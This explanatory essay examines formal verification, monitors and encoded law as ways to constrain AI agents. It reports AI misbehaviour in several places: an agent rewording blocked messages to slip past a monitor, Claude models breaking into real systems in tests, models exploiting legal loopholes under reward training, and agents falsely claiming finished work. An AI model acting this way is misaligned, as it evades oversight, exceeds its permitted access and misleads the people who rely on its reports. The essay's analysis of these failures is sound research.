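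The solver did not consistently help on workplace conduct. The paper's introduction attributes this to extraction errors, but the explanation in its results section is more convincing. The rules were simple, such as a ban on working while drunk, so once a model had decided whether a situation broke one, the solver had nothing left to do. The models were also right at least 95% of the time without it.

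### Letting a language model decide a predicate

Most business policies mix objective and subjective conditions. A common compromise is to write the rule in logic and use a language model to evaluate the subjective conditions, as in the FORGE policy that uses a model to detect private information in replies. The monitor can still guarantee that it runs the model on every relevant action, acts on the output and applies the other conditions correctly, but the model's output may be wrong.

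The damage a wrong verdict can do depends on where the predicate stands in the policy. Compare two ways for the shop to use a model's judgment:

- deny a refund above $500 without approval, and also deny any refund that the model considers suspicious;
- deny a refund above $500 without approval, unless the model considers the goods defective.

Under the first policy, a customer who deceives the model may get money the shop doesn't owe, but never more than $500 in one payment without approval. Under the second, a photograph of somebody else's broken washing machine is enough to remove the approval requirement, and the agent could pay $5,000. A proof of the $500 limit holds despite the model's mistakes only if the model can add restrictions but not lift them.

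Repeated attempts weaken the compromise further. An agent that learns why the monitor blocked a message can rewrite it and try again. If the model misses 5% of private disclosures and its errors are independent, ten attempts have about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of getting at least one through. Real errors are not independent, so the actual chance could be lower, because a model that detects a disclosure once will often detect it again in other words, or higher, because the agent can learn from the explanations. The operator can limit the number of attempts with an ordinary formal rule.

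### Guaranteed Safe AI

Some researchers want proofs about an AI system's effects on the wider world, which depend on many more facts than a refund does. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a family of approaches with three parts:

- a safety specification, which describes mathematically which effects are acceptable;
- a world model, which describes how the system's outputs affect the world, including what is uncertain;
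- a verifier, which shows that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or puts a bound on the probability that it doesn't.

One of their examples is an AI system that screens DNA sequences before a laboratory makes them. The specification requires it to reject sequences that could help produce a pathogen or a toxin. The world model relates molecular structure to disease, and the verifier has to show that the risk from each accepted sequence stays below a fixed limit.

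The specification and the world model are R and M on a larger scale. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 0.01%, this lower bound is about 90% after 1,000 steps and 37% after 10,000. They also want software to watch for signs that the world model is wrong and to hand control to a simpler backup system if it finds any.

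### Whether anyone can specify harm

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that "harm" is a vague predicate and that people disagree about some cases. A measurable substitute may track harm well in ordinary conditions but stop tracking it once a capable system optimises for the substitute. Learning the specification from people's choices has the same difficulty as predicting the shop owner's judgments from her past refunds.

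They rank possible specifications from 0, for no specification, to 7, for a complete account of everything people might want in every context. Hand-written rules for a few limited properties are at level 3. Logical rules with predicates that a neural network evaluates are at level 4, so the proposal includes the compromise described above.

Supporters answer the objection about harm mainly by proposing narrower specifications. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that a specification can define conditions to avoid in one setting without describing human preferences as a whole. For a power grid, it might set limits on voltage and frequency. Sometimes engineers need to prove only that a trusted backup controller could still return the system to safety if it took over now. Ammann adds that people using other approaches to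 AI safety also have to say what they want, and that an explicit specification can at least be inspected and criticised.

This works where harm can happen in only a few known ways, which isn't always the case. A commenter on a critical essay describes a program that is proven to do what its owner wants but might also send a series of ordinary requests that happens to trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database server. To rule this out, the specification would have to cover every server the program could reach. A ban on all outside effects would be easy to write but would make the program useless.

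Ammann agrees that the approach does not suit chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended. Yet the approach is meant for systems that may be able to exploit human psychology, and another commenter asks how anyone could write a specification that rules this out. Ammann gives a partial answer in a reply to critics. If a task has a provably unique solution, the system can only give that solution or decline, so it has almost no room to add anything else. But many valuable tasks, such as writing to a distressed customer, have no unique solution.

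### The dispute over the world model

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to symbols, and that nobody can describe the physical world in symbols precisely enough to prove strong claims about it. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used formal verification to look for bugs in the landing software, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely. By one analysis, software accounts for about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission fails, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of that risk.

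Dickson thinks the most serious threats from AI are harder still to model. Predicting whether a new virus harms people would require simulating it in a human body for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered a single very simple cell for 20 minutes.

Ammann replies that a world model needs to be sound but doesn't need to be precise. A sound overapproximation allows for everything that can really happen, and usually for more. For example, a model that only bounds a temperature below 50 degrees can be right without predicting the temperature. In the notation used earlier, soundness is the missing premise B(P, W) ⊆ B(P, M).

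It is easy to make a model sound by allowing anything to happen in it, but nobody could prove a useful system safe in such a model. The disagreement is about whether a model of a complicated part of the world can be both sound and informative enough for a proof. One critic of Ammann's reply calls the idea that it can be both "risible".

Ammann's own example is a guarantee that a virus cannot infect people. Scientists would check each of the virus's proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, to see whether any pair could let the virus in, instead of simulating a body. Because this check is cautious, it would also exclude some useful gene therapies. Hatfield-Dodds says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that biological proofs of this general kind are far beyond current science, partly because biologists don't know what much of human RNA does.

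Even if the biology were feasible, checking that a virus cannot enter human cells would not show that it is harmless. A virus that destroyed the wheat crop would pass. The requirement gap would remain even if the world model were sound.

Dickson also writes that supporters mostly expect guarantees of a 0% failure rate. Martinez Suñe replies that the proposal is for a quantified limit on risk, and *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* confirms this. But a limit of, say, 1% is only as reliable as the estimate of how often the world model is wrong, and that estimate has to come from observation because it can't be proved within the model.

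The critic who found the idea laughable supports monitoring a system while it runs, but sees no point in it for anyone who believes they have a guarantee. This objection is weak because the guarantee holds only if the world model is accurate, and monitoring tests whether it is. But monitoring can detect an error only after events have departed from the model. That may be early enough to switch a power grid to a backup controller, but too late to contain a virus that has already left the laboratory.

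Dickson also raises a version of the problem of false labels. Someone who receives a proof about a DNA synthesiser has to know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes, with no hidden changes or manufacturing faults. Ammann proposes cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware, but concedes that people would have to be able to trust the hardware too.

The two sides are much closer on software. Steve Omohundro, another co-author of the proposal, stresses that engineers can design new systems with verification in mind and don't have to verify existing ones as they are. Dickson expects verified code to be worthwhile for AI systems that run power plants and water treatment. Hatfield-Dodds also favours verified software, but not as a substitute for other work on AI safety.

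### The Safeguarded AI programme in late 2026

The largest test of these ideas has also moved towards software. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, backs a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple originally directed. Its aims in 2024 were to show that AI could manage safety-critical physical systems under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

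In November 2025 Dalrymple wrote in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* that the programme had dropped its plan to develop specialised AI models because general-purpose models were improving faster than expected and would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work to open-source tools for modelling and verification. It later cancelled the second phase of its physical applications and made cybersecurity the priority, according to its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*.

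The programme runs until the end of 2027. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists both active and completed theory projects, along with open rolling funding for teams that build and verify security-critical components. The physical projects from the first phase continue to their planned end. In one, researchers interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of how the chains operate.

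ARIA attributes the change to the pace of AI progress, not to a finding that physical systems cannot be modelled. Still, the programme will now produce less evidence on the question that most divides Dickson and Ammann. Its updated thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), also recognises that as AI takes over the search for proofs and makes them easier to produce, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", so mistakes in them matter more. The programme is funding tools to help people examine both.

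### Proofs about the boundary of an agent

A less ambitious approach verifies only what an agent can send into the world, without modelling the world itself. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) verified PocketFlow, a small framework for building agents. Their proof, like Tether's, assumes nothing about the language model's behaviour. The framework must produce only permitted effects, whatever action the model requests. Their test policy lets the agent read files in only one folder, call only listed tools and take a limited number of steps.

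This method can express properties of the requested action, its details, its immediate effect and the state of the system. It could express "No refund above $500 goes out without an approval on record", but not "The agent never misleads a customer about a refund", because that depends on what the agent's words mean, and Moon and Varshney place truthfulness and manipulation outside the method's scope. The guarantee also weakens as the list of possible actions broadens. If one permitted action is to run any command on the computer, the proof rules out very little.

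Like FORGE's guarantee, the proof assumes that the agent cannot bypass the software that checks its actions. Whether this is true depends on how the machine is set up, so the assumption can be false. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. The models' instructions described the setting as a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Moon and Varshney recommend running a verified framework inside a sandbox, which restricts what the whole program can reach, in case something bypasses the verified boundary.

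Their experiments also produced a safety condition that was true for the wrong reason. They used language models to write the formal specification from a template that listed what to track. They normally hid the agent's code from the model that wrote the safety conditions, so that it couldn't simply describe what the code already did. In a comparison run, they gave the model the code of an agent that searched documents to answer questions. The template had no field for this agent's main actions, and the model identified the mismatch and left the corresponding field empty.

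The safety condition applied to every item in that field. In logic it had this form:

for every x in L: permitted(x).

The condition is vacuously true when the list L is empty. The verifier accepted the specification, which also passed three quality checks. One of these checked for vacuity, but in a different part of the proof. The agent's actions would have gone unmonitored despite a valid proof of safety. In the normal setup, where the model couldn't see the code, it recorded the actions under the template's existing names, so the condition applied to them.

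A single comparison shows that this can happen, but not how often. Moon and Varshney propose also checking that each safety condition applies to at least one item in some state the system can reach. This check would detect an empty list, but not one that records only some of the agent's actions.

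## Why meeting a formal rule is not the same as obeying the law

The shop's owner can settle a doubt about her refund policy by deciding what she wants it to mean, but she cannot do this with consumer law. Legislators and regulators write legal rules, and courts interpret them, sometimes years after the conduct they are judging. An operator who wants an agent to obey the law therefore has to formalise rules whose meaning other people decide.

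### Fixed rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish fixed rules from standards. A fixed rule, such as a speed limit of 65 miles per hour or a 30-day deadline, sets in advance what is allowed. A standard, such as a duty to drive at a "reasonable" speed, leaves that decision to whoever judges the case afterwards. Each has a drawback. A driver doing 70 on an empty road in sunshine breaks the speed limit, while one doing 60 in fog does not. Someone applying the "reasonable" standard can judge both drivers correctly, but neither driver knows beforehand exactly how fast is too fast.

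A fixed rule, such as a speed limit of 65, is easy to write in logic. A standard, such as a requirement to drive at a reasonable speed, leaves an engineer with two options. She can replace "reasonable" with a number, which changes the law, or she can keep it as a predicate and have a person or a language model decide each case. With the second option, a proof assumes those decisions are correct. *Code-ifying the Law* (Escher, Bilik and colleagues, 2024) describes legal scholar Harry Surden's influential view that software suits areas of law where officials' decisions are predictable. Personal income tax is the usual example.

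### Vehicles in the park

Even fixed rules leave some cases open. In 1958 the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that bans vehicles from a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but may or may not cover bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart held that a general word has a core of settled meaning and, around it, debatable cases that a judge has to decide because the word alone does not settle them. In *The Concept of Law* (1961) he called this open texture, the unavoidable uncertainty about whether a general term applies to a case the rule's drafters did not foresee.

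Hart traced the uncertainty partly to language and partly to unsettled aims. A council that bans vehicles to keep a park peaceful may never have considered whether children's pleasure in electric toy cars is worth some noise. If it hasn't, an engineer has no decision to encode until the question comes up. The airline in Anthropic's test may likewise not have decided what it wanted on cabin upgrades.

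The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller replied to the park example in 1958, arguing that words alone do not settle even the core cases. Suppose some local patriots want to put an army truck in perfect working order on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle by any ordinary definition, yet few people would be sure that the ban applies. Fuller also imagined two men arrested under a law against sleeping in railway stations. One was a passenger who had dozed off upright at 3 a.m. while waiting for a delayed train. The other had settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow but was still awake. A sensible judge might fine only the second man, although only the first was asleep. In Fuller's view, people always read a rule in light of its purpose, and a case looks plain when that purpose is obvious.

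If Hart is right, an operator can encode the core of a rule and refer doubtful cases to a person. A monitor at the park gate could turn away cars and trucks, admit pedestrians and call the warden about everything else. If Fuller is right, this design can fail even in the cases that seem easy, because the monitor would turn away the memorial truck or an ambulance without calling the warden. The council could add exceptions for memorials and ambulances, but it would soon run into McCarthy's qualification problem.

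Fuller's examples are rare, so Hart's design could still work well at most park gates. It is less safe when the people or agents bound by a rule benefit from finding unusual cases.

### The US market access rule, clause by clause

Rule 15c3-5 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) mixes fixed requirements with standards. It applies to brokers and dealers who can trade directly on an exchange or who give customers that access. It aims to stop faulty or excessive orders before they reach the market. The rule covers both computer-generated orders and those a trader types in, according to the SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), so an AI agent's orders would fall under it. The table covers the main provisions in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011).

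| Provision | What software can check | What somebody has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| (b) A documented system of controls | Whether the controls are running and the documents are on file | Whether the controls are "reasonably designed" to manage the risks |
| (c)(1)(i) Credit and capital | Whether an order would take a customer's or the broker's total over a preset limit | Whether the limit is "appropriate" |
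| (c)(1)(ii) Erroneous orders | Whether an order exceeds a price or size limit or repeats an earlier one | Whether the limits are "appropriate" and whether a repeated order is a mistake |
| (c)(2)(i) Legal requirements that apply before an order | Each requirement that someone has encoded | Whether the encoded requirements include all that apply |
| (c)(2)(ii)–(iii) Restricted securities and authorised users | Whether the security, person or account is on a list | Whether the lists are correct |
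| (c)(2)(iv) Reports after each trade | Whether the reports go out immediately | Which staff are "appropriate" to receive them |
| (d) Control of the system | Which accounts can change the settings | Whether the broker has "direct and exclusive control" |
| (e) Regular review | Whether the broker has filed an annual review and the chief executive's certificate | Whether the review was good enough |

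The capital threshold is the easiest part to formalise. For a customer c it might read:

for every order o from c: if exposure(c) + value(o) > limit(c), then reject(o).

If the running total is correct, an engineer could prove that accepted orders never take a customer over the limit. The proof would be equally valid whether the limit was $1 million or $1 trillion.

The broker must also calculate the total carefully, because the rule requires limits "in the aggregate". If a customer has a limit of $10 million and the broker's separate control systems for two exchanges each enforce it independently, the customer can reach $20 million, just as the shop's customer collected two refunds of $400. SEC staff therefore expect a broker with several control systems to coordinate them.

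Commission staff also say that choosing the limit requires "reasonable business judgment" about a customer's business, finances and trading patterns. The broker must be ready to show why it picked a particular figure, how the figure meaningfully limits the broker's exposure, and how it checks that the figure is still suitable. The staff's views do not bind the Commission, but they make clear that an examiner would want reasons as well as a working limit.

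Provision (c)(2)(i) is harder to formalize because it refers to every federal securities law and every exchange rule that applies to market access. Its formal version would have to contain the formal versions of all of those. Many of them contain standards of their own, and regulators keep amending them.

### Working limits that broke the rule

A broker can enforce its limits without error and still violate the rule. The SEC announced in the press release *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016) that Merrill Lynch would pay $12.5 million because it had set its limits too high to be effective. For one stock that traded about 79,000 shares on a normal day, the firm allowed orders of up to 5 million shares, or about 63 days of trading. The firm had limits as high as 25 million shares for some other trading strategies, and cut these to 50,000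 after the investigation began.

The SEC found that Merrill Lynch had disrupted the market at least 15 times between late 2012 and mid-2014. Two stocks briefly fell 99%. The firm settled without admitting or denying the findings.

*Merrill Lynch Settles SEC Market Access Charges*, an article on the law blog SEC Actions, describes Merrill Lynch's order-size limits as hard blocks, meaning that the software automatically stopped any larger order. An engineer could have correctly proved that no order above 5 million shares would reach the market, but the limit itself was wrong. The firm's senior managers had chosen many of the limits.

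### The Lean-Agent Protocol

Rashie (2026), in *Type-Checked Compliance*, claims that formal proof can satisfy Rule 15c3-5. In the proposed Lean-Agent Protocol, Harmonic's Aristotle translates a firm's policies into Lean. Each order that an AI agent proposes becomes a statement for Lean to check, and the order goes out only if Lean can prove that it satisfies the policies. According to Rashie, the protocol "directly satisfies the rigid mandates" of the rule and would make firms "absolutely impervious to regulatory violations".

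Refusing an order when the proof fails is a sensible default, and for a numerical limit it gives much better assurance than asking a language model whether the order looks acceptable. But if Merrill Lynch had written its limits in Lean, the proof for an order of 4 million shares would have succeeded because the limit was 5 million, and the firm would still have broken the rule.

Rashie also argues that a probabilistic filter cannot give a broker "direct and exclusive control", since a filter that stops 99.9% of bad trades still lets some through. SEC staff interpret the phrase as a requirement about who is in charge, so the broker must be able to monitor the controls directly and must be the only one able to adjust them. The staff even accept manual checks for orders that people handle entirely by hand, although people are not deterministic either. A filter that missed one bad trade in a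 thousand might well fail the separate test of reasonable design, depending on what the missed trades could do.

Other parts of the proposal fit the rule poorly. Rashie describes the limits as immutable axioms, but the staff expect brokers to change limits promptly when circumstances change, even during the trading day. An engineer could fix this by making the limit an input to the proof, but then the firm would have to control who sets the input. The staff also forbid brokers from relying only on a technology provider's assurances, so a firm would have to examine the protocol for itself, including Aristotle's translations.

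Nobody knows how accurate those translations would be. Rashie reports no test of the protocol and proposes measuring translation errors in the first phase of introducing it. Rashie acknowledges that if an attacker tricks Aristotle into giving a forbidden action the symbol for a permitted one, Lean will approve the action. The paper also wrongly presents the trading firm Knight Capital's $440 million loss in 2012 as one of the failures that led to the rule. The SEC had adopted the rule in 2010 and later fined Knight $12 million for violating it.

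A proof could show an examiner that a broker's software enforces the limits the broker chose, but the broker would still have to justify those limits.

### What happens when people encode a law

Programmers can enforce the same law very differently, even when it seems to consist of fixed rules. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and colleagues tested this in *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013) by recording a car's speed during an hour-long commute and having 52 programmers each write a program to issue speeding tickets. The number of tickets ranged from none to one for every sensor reading above the limit, according to *Strict-ish liability?*, a Practical Ethics blog post about the experiment.

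The programmers agreed about the speeds and the limits but not about what counted as an offence. If a sensor takes a reading every second and a driver exceeds the limit for five minutes, the program could issue one ticket or 300. Police officers with speed guns rarely face this question, because they see only a moment of each journey. The programmers also had to decide whether to tolerate small excesses, since the test car went over the limit on hills even with its cruise control set to the limit. One group of programmers worked from a specification that had been through legal review, and their results still varied, but less.

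Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) describes this gap as a choice between the letter of the law and its intent. Programmers who had written programs to police roads were asked whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs. All said no except one, who said she would if she could write in an exemption for herself.

Even people with legal training can disagree about how to turn a law into formal rules. In *Encoding legislation* (Witt, Huggins and colleagues, 2024), legally trained participants spent two weeks converting parts of Australia's Copyright Act into code. Checks on how they used the programming language made their versions more alike, but disputes about meaning remained, for instance over ambiguous sentences and references to other texts. Resolving these disputes took legal judgment, and some uncertainty depended on facts that nobody could know in advance.

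Escher and colleagues watched 15 teams turn part of the US Bankruptcy Code into a tool that advises people which debts they can have cancelled. Nine teams had one or two computer science students, and six paired a computer science student with a law student. The text covers debts from fraud, student loans, and child support and similar obligations. Someone may have all three, so the tool should consider each separately, but only two of the 15 tools did. Some teams thought a person could escape a fraud debt by enrolling in a course, and others thought anyone who had ever paid child support could not file for bankruptcy.

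Having a law student on the team did not clearly help. One of the six mixed teams got the structure right, compared with one of the other nine, though these numbers are too small to show that lawyers make no difference. The law students generally understood the statute, but some of that knowledge was lost because they passed it on in outlines and flowcharts that left gaps, and their partners followed the outlines even when the law students corrected them aloud. In the mixed team that succeeded, the law student learned how the program worked and wrote the final instructions in a form close to code.

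The same statute lets people escape a student loan if repaying it would cause "undue hardship", which is a standard. Six of the computer science teams copied the phrase into a question for the user, who would have to guess its meaning. Two borrowed a definition from an unrelated law, and one left the exception out. Five of the six mixed teams turned the courts' tests for hardship into definite conditions, but made them stricter than the law. The sixth sent users to a lawyer. The participants were students with a few hours for the task, so experienced teams should do better. But none of the teams noticed the errors in their tools, and the people who rely on such tools are even less likely to notice them.

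### Where encoding works

Governments have to turn some laws into software because they calculate taxes and benefits for millions of people. Engineers once tried to do this by translating the law literally. Burdon, Huggins and colleagues (2024) explain in *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches* that researchers now question that approach and are trying methods of interpretation that bring code and law closer together.

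The best results come from languages designed for writing law as code. One such language, M++, describes the provisions of the French tax code. *Programming Languages and Law* (2022) praises it for following the tax code section by section and clause by clause, and for being well suited to proofs of correctness. When a program has the same structure as the law, a reviewer can check one provision at a time, and an amendment to one clause usually requires changing the program in only one place.

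Catala, a programming language that Denis Merigoux and colleagues presented in 2021, extends this approach. Programmers and lawyers work on the same document, with each piece of code directly below the legal text it implements. The language has built-in support for stating a general rule in one place and its exceptions in another, as statutes do, which is a form of the default reasoning that McCarthy studied. When Merigoux and colleagues encoded the rules for French family benefits, they found a bug in the official software.

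These successes are in areas where the law is mostly arithmetic on recorded facts, and where experts can spend far longer than the student teams had. Some questions still need judgment, such as whether two people live together as a couple. Catala can calculate a benefit correctly for either answer, but an official has to supply the answer. Nair, Lipka and Daly's results on income tax suggest that automatic translation is less advanced.

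### Robodebt

In Australia's Robodebt scheme, software applied a clear rule that was not the law. From 2015 to 2019, the government used the scheme to demand money from people who had received welfare payments. Those payments depended on a person's earnings each fortnight, but the tax office mostly had annual totals. The software divided a person's annual income evenly over the year and treated the average as their fortnightly earnings unless they proved otherwise.

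Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of a year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13. She correctly reports no income while on benefits. Her annual income is A$26,000, so the software calculates an average of A$1,000 a fortnight, counts that amount as unreported income for each fortnight she was on benefits, and raises a debt she doesn't owe.

The Royal Commission into the scheme reported in July 2023 that it had been "neither fair nor legal". The law required the government to use actual fortnightly income, and government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging was inconsistent with the law. A federal judge found in 2021 that the government had wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people.

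Robodebt's formal rule matched the government's intent to use income averages, but that intent was unlawful. A proof that the software averaged income correctly would not have helped the people affected. Open texture did not cause the failure, since a fortnight is a definite period and welfare payments are supposed to be easy to automate. Escher and colleagues cite research that attributes the scheme's poor design to officials' wish to be tough on welfare and save money.

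### Reinforcement learning and loopholes

Robodebt was harsher than the law allowed. An agent can also stay within the words of a law while defeating its purpose. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) studied whether language models learn to do this when they are trained to maximise a reward. It introduced SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated rule systems. Of these, 32 came from real rules whose loopholes the authorities later closed by amendment. The researchers removed the amendments to see whether a model would find the loopholes again. Another 20 were invented, and the last 20 moved the same invented rules to fictional worlds.

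In each round of training, the process was as follows:

1. The model, a relatively small one called Qwen3-30B-A3B, received the rules and the scoring system and wrote plans for getting a high score. Its instructions did not mention loopholes.
2. A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, translated each plan into actions, worked out their effects in the simulated society and calculated a score.
3. The software turned each successful loophole into a new rule against it, called a patch, and added the patch to the model's instructions.
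4. Training made the model more likely to write plans like those that had scored well without violating a patch.

One of the simulations concerns the Hatch–Waxman Act, a US law on generic drugs. A drug company could once use patent lawsuits to delay a generic competitor several times, by 30 months each time. Each delay was legal, but together they undermined the law's aim of bringing cheaper drugs to market, and in 2003 Congress limited companies to one delay per application. This was the first loophole the model found. Its later discoveries resembled practices that the Supreme Court restricted in 2013, and others that Congress has debated but not banned.

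The table shows what share of the known loopholes each method found, averaged over the simulations in each set. All the methods were allowed the same number of plans.

| Method | Real rules | Invented rules | Fictional worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many plans from the original model | 53.75% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Repeated prompting with the growing list of patches | 42.81% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
| Evolutionary search over prompts | 53.44% | 52.39% | 59.49% |
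| Reinforcement learning | 61.25% | 51.95% | 52.10% |

Liu, Mou and colleagues emphasise the 61.25%, but the original model found more than half of the real loopholes without any extra training. Reinforcement learning raised that share by 7.5 percentage points, and in the fictional worlds the trained model did worse than the original. The real loopholes are public knowledge, so the model may have read about many of them. Memory explains less for the invented rules, where the model still found about half of the loopholes. The results therefore show fairly clearly that models exploit loopholes when given a score to maximise, but they only modestly support the claim that reinforcement learning makes this worse.

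The safeguards had little effect. Models often refused when asked directly for loopholes, but almost never when asked to maximise a score. When the trained model reviewed its own loopholes, it flagged only 37% as exploitative. Multiplying the penalties in the scoring system by 20 delayed the first success but did not prevent most of the later ones. Patches often blocked a plan as worded but left the underlying trick available.

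All of this happened in a simulation that one language model, Gemini 3 Flash, ran and scored. The model also decided whether a plan matched a known loophole. Its verdicts agreed with people's in 93 of 100 cases, and people accepted about 90% of its translations of plans into actions. But a real loophole also has to survive courts, regulators and angry customers. A broad plan can also match too many loopholes too easily. In a simulation about airline fares, a single plan matched nine of ten known loopholes, partly because it included advice to pack only hand luggage and to keep frequent-flyer accounts off unusual bookings. The second tip mainly helps a traveller who expects the airline to object, so it is closer to avoiding detection than to complying. Liu, Mou and colleagues say that their results are evidence of a mechanism and do not measure real economic damage.

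They also suggest that a legislature could run the method on a draft law and have experts review the loopholes it finds before anyone can exploit them.

### Law-following AI

Operators would not have to encode the law in advance if agents could apply it themselves. In 2025, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that developers build "law-following" agents, which would refuse illegal orders and would not break the law to carry out legal ones. They also proposed that the law require this design in some settings. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarises the arguments of more than forty scholars who discussed the idea in Cambridge.

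Supporters prefer the law to a developer's moral principles because elected legislatures made it, its sources are well known, and courts can resolve disputes about it. They think the case is strongest for agents that do the work of government officials. Officials are often immune from lawsuits, but they may still refuse illegal orders out of conscience or fear of prison or disgrace. An agent that only did what its superiors wanted would have none of these reasons to refuse.

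A law-following agent might have refused to send out the Robodebt demands. But officials could also have given it a legal opinion that averaging was lawful, and it would have had to decide whether to believe them. Somebody has to interpret the law for the agent, and each candidate has drawbacks:

- A human lawyer could answer every legal question, but the agent would then lose much of its speed.
- The operator could decide, but then the agent would be no check on an operator who wants to break the law.
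- The agent could predict what a court would decide. This works best where courts have already decided similar cases, and a prediction alone does not give the people affected a reason they can challenge.
- The developer could build in a method of interpretation, and would then be making legal choices for everybody who uses the agent or deals with it.

The last option raises Hart and Fuller's dispute again. The workshop's participants asked whether an agent should be a textualist, who follows the words, or a purposivist, who follows the aim. A textualist agent would refuse to deliver the memorial truck, while a purposivist one would probably deliver it. But a purposivist agent could also break a rule that obstructs its task, on the grounds that the rule's purpose does not apply, and its operator could prove much less about its behaviour than about a textualist's. An ambiguous law may also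 determine how money is divided between companies and consumers, so an agent working for a shop would have a reason to read it in the shop's favour. Choi and colleagues found that stronger models exploit ambiguity in this way when they have a conflicting goal.

Models' knowledge of the law is improving quickly. According to the workshop's report, GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B in law school exams in 2022, while OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades in 2025. On LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tasks, GPT-5 scored almost 20 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5, and the newest models are probably better still. But a student taking an exam already knows there is a legal question, whereas an agent at work has to notice one while doing something else. The 37% that SocioHack's model flagged suggests that a model can miss most of the problems in its own plans even when asked to look for them.

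An agent that always obeyed the law could cause a different problem. *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) argues that legislators wrote many laws assuming that people would enforce them with some leniency. Even red-light cameras often give drivers a grace period of one or two tenths of a second. If agents obeyed every rule exactly, rules that officials rarely enforce would restrict people in ways legislators never planned. The paper recommends that anyone who automates one stage of enforcement deliberately keep human discretion in another.

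An organisation can handle doubtful cases by estimating the probability of a violation instead of requiring a yes or no. In the framework of Kaptein and colleagues, each policy estimates this probability for an agent's next action, and the organisation tries to keep the expected number of violations within a chosen limit. This suits open-textured terms better than a proof does because it makes the doubt explicit. It also forces the organisation to decide how much illegality to risk. At a 2% chance per action, 10,000 actions would produce about 200 violations. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that making such probabilities accurate is an unsolved problem, and there are no past decisions to check them against when no court has interpreted the legal term.

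If a developer misread a statute when writing an agent's formal rules, every copy of the agent would apply the mistake at once, and the people turned away might never learn that the law allowed another answer. A judge's misreading affects only the parties to one case, and a higher court can correct it.

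## How well people review specifications, and what is left to them

Someone who compares an agent's formal rules with the statute or the shop owner's wishes could catch a misreading before any copy of the agent applies it. Recent designs for supervising agents rely on such reviews. Software does the routine checks, while people approve the specification, settle its unclear clauses, decide exceptional cases and judge the results. Experiments suggest that people are worse at approving specifications than these designs assume.

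### What recent designs ask of people

Sion and April want people to review a document called a Verification Contract instead of the code. For each requirement, it lists claims that could turn out to be false and the evidence needed to support each one. In their example of a service that stores private documents, one claim is that no user's request ever returns another user's document, whether through a search, a list or an export. The contract also records open questions, such as whether an administrator may read everything. A person approves it before an agent writes any code, so the agent cannot adjust the claims to suit its program. Finally, a person reads a report on which claims held, which failed and which nobody could check, and decides whether to release the software.

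Software can find some of the open questions. In Sion and April's experiment, language models that wrote tests from a specification without seeing the program reported at least one open question in 91% of runs. The researchers deliberately left five points open in one specification. Claude Sonnet 5.5 asked about two of them in at least three runs out of five. It never raised either when it could see the program from the start, perhaps because the program already settled them. GPT-5.5 never raised either, and neither model asked about the administrator. The human part of the design is untested. The experiment produced no contracts or reports for anyone to approve, and Sion and April say a user study is still needed.

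*Who Holds the Pen?* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes SpecHarness, a system that uses a language model to split an agent's instructions into separate requirements, then sorts each one as blocking or advisory. A requirement can block the agent only if it is mandatory, its details come from the instructions, and a reliable check exists for it. Ambiguous, subjective or conflicting requirements stay advisory, so the agent still reads them but can ignore them. For example, SpecHarness could reject a table for missing a column, but not for being hard to read.

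On 87 tasks, SpecHarness raised the average success rate of seven models from 61.1% to 73.1%. Without it, agents declared the work finished but failed the official tests in 32.8% of all runs. With it, they did so in 12.8%. Letting checks block the agent only after they have qualified as reliable also seems justified. When checks could block without qualifying first, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate fell from 85.1% to 79.3%.

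SpecHarness does not send the advisory requirements to a person. Unless the operator adds that step, the agent alone decides whether its reply to an angry customer was polite enough.

In *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes*, Prifti, De Meo and Provetti (2026) propose a formal language for describing how people and agents share the work of developing software. Automatic checks sort problems into those the agent can try to repair and those that stop the work. A person has to decide only when the agent has run out of repair attempts or when no agent could resolve the problem, for instance because the specification contradicts a known requirement. This turns many otherwise unnoticed failures into visible halts, but somebody has to be available to deal with them.

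### The assurance-revision loop

People also learn what they want from watching an agent at work. Krentsel and colleagues propose a process for using what they learn, which they call the assurance-revision loop. In ordinary development, an agent revises a program until it passes a fixed set of checks. The assurance-revision loop revises the checks and the assumptions behind them. Any evidence that weakens confidence in the system can start it, before or after release:

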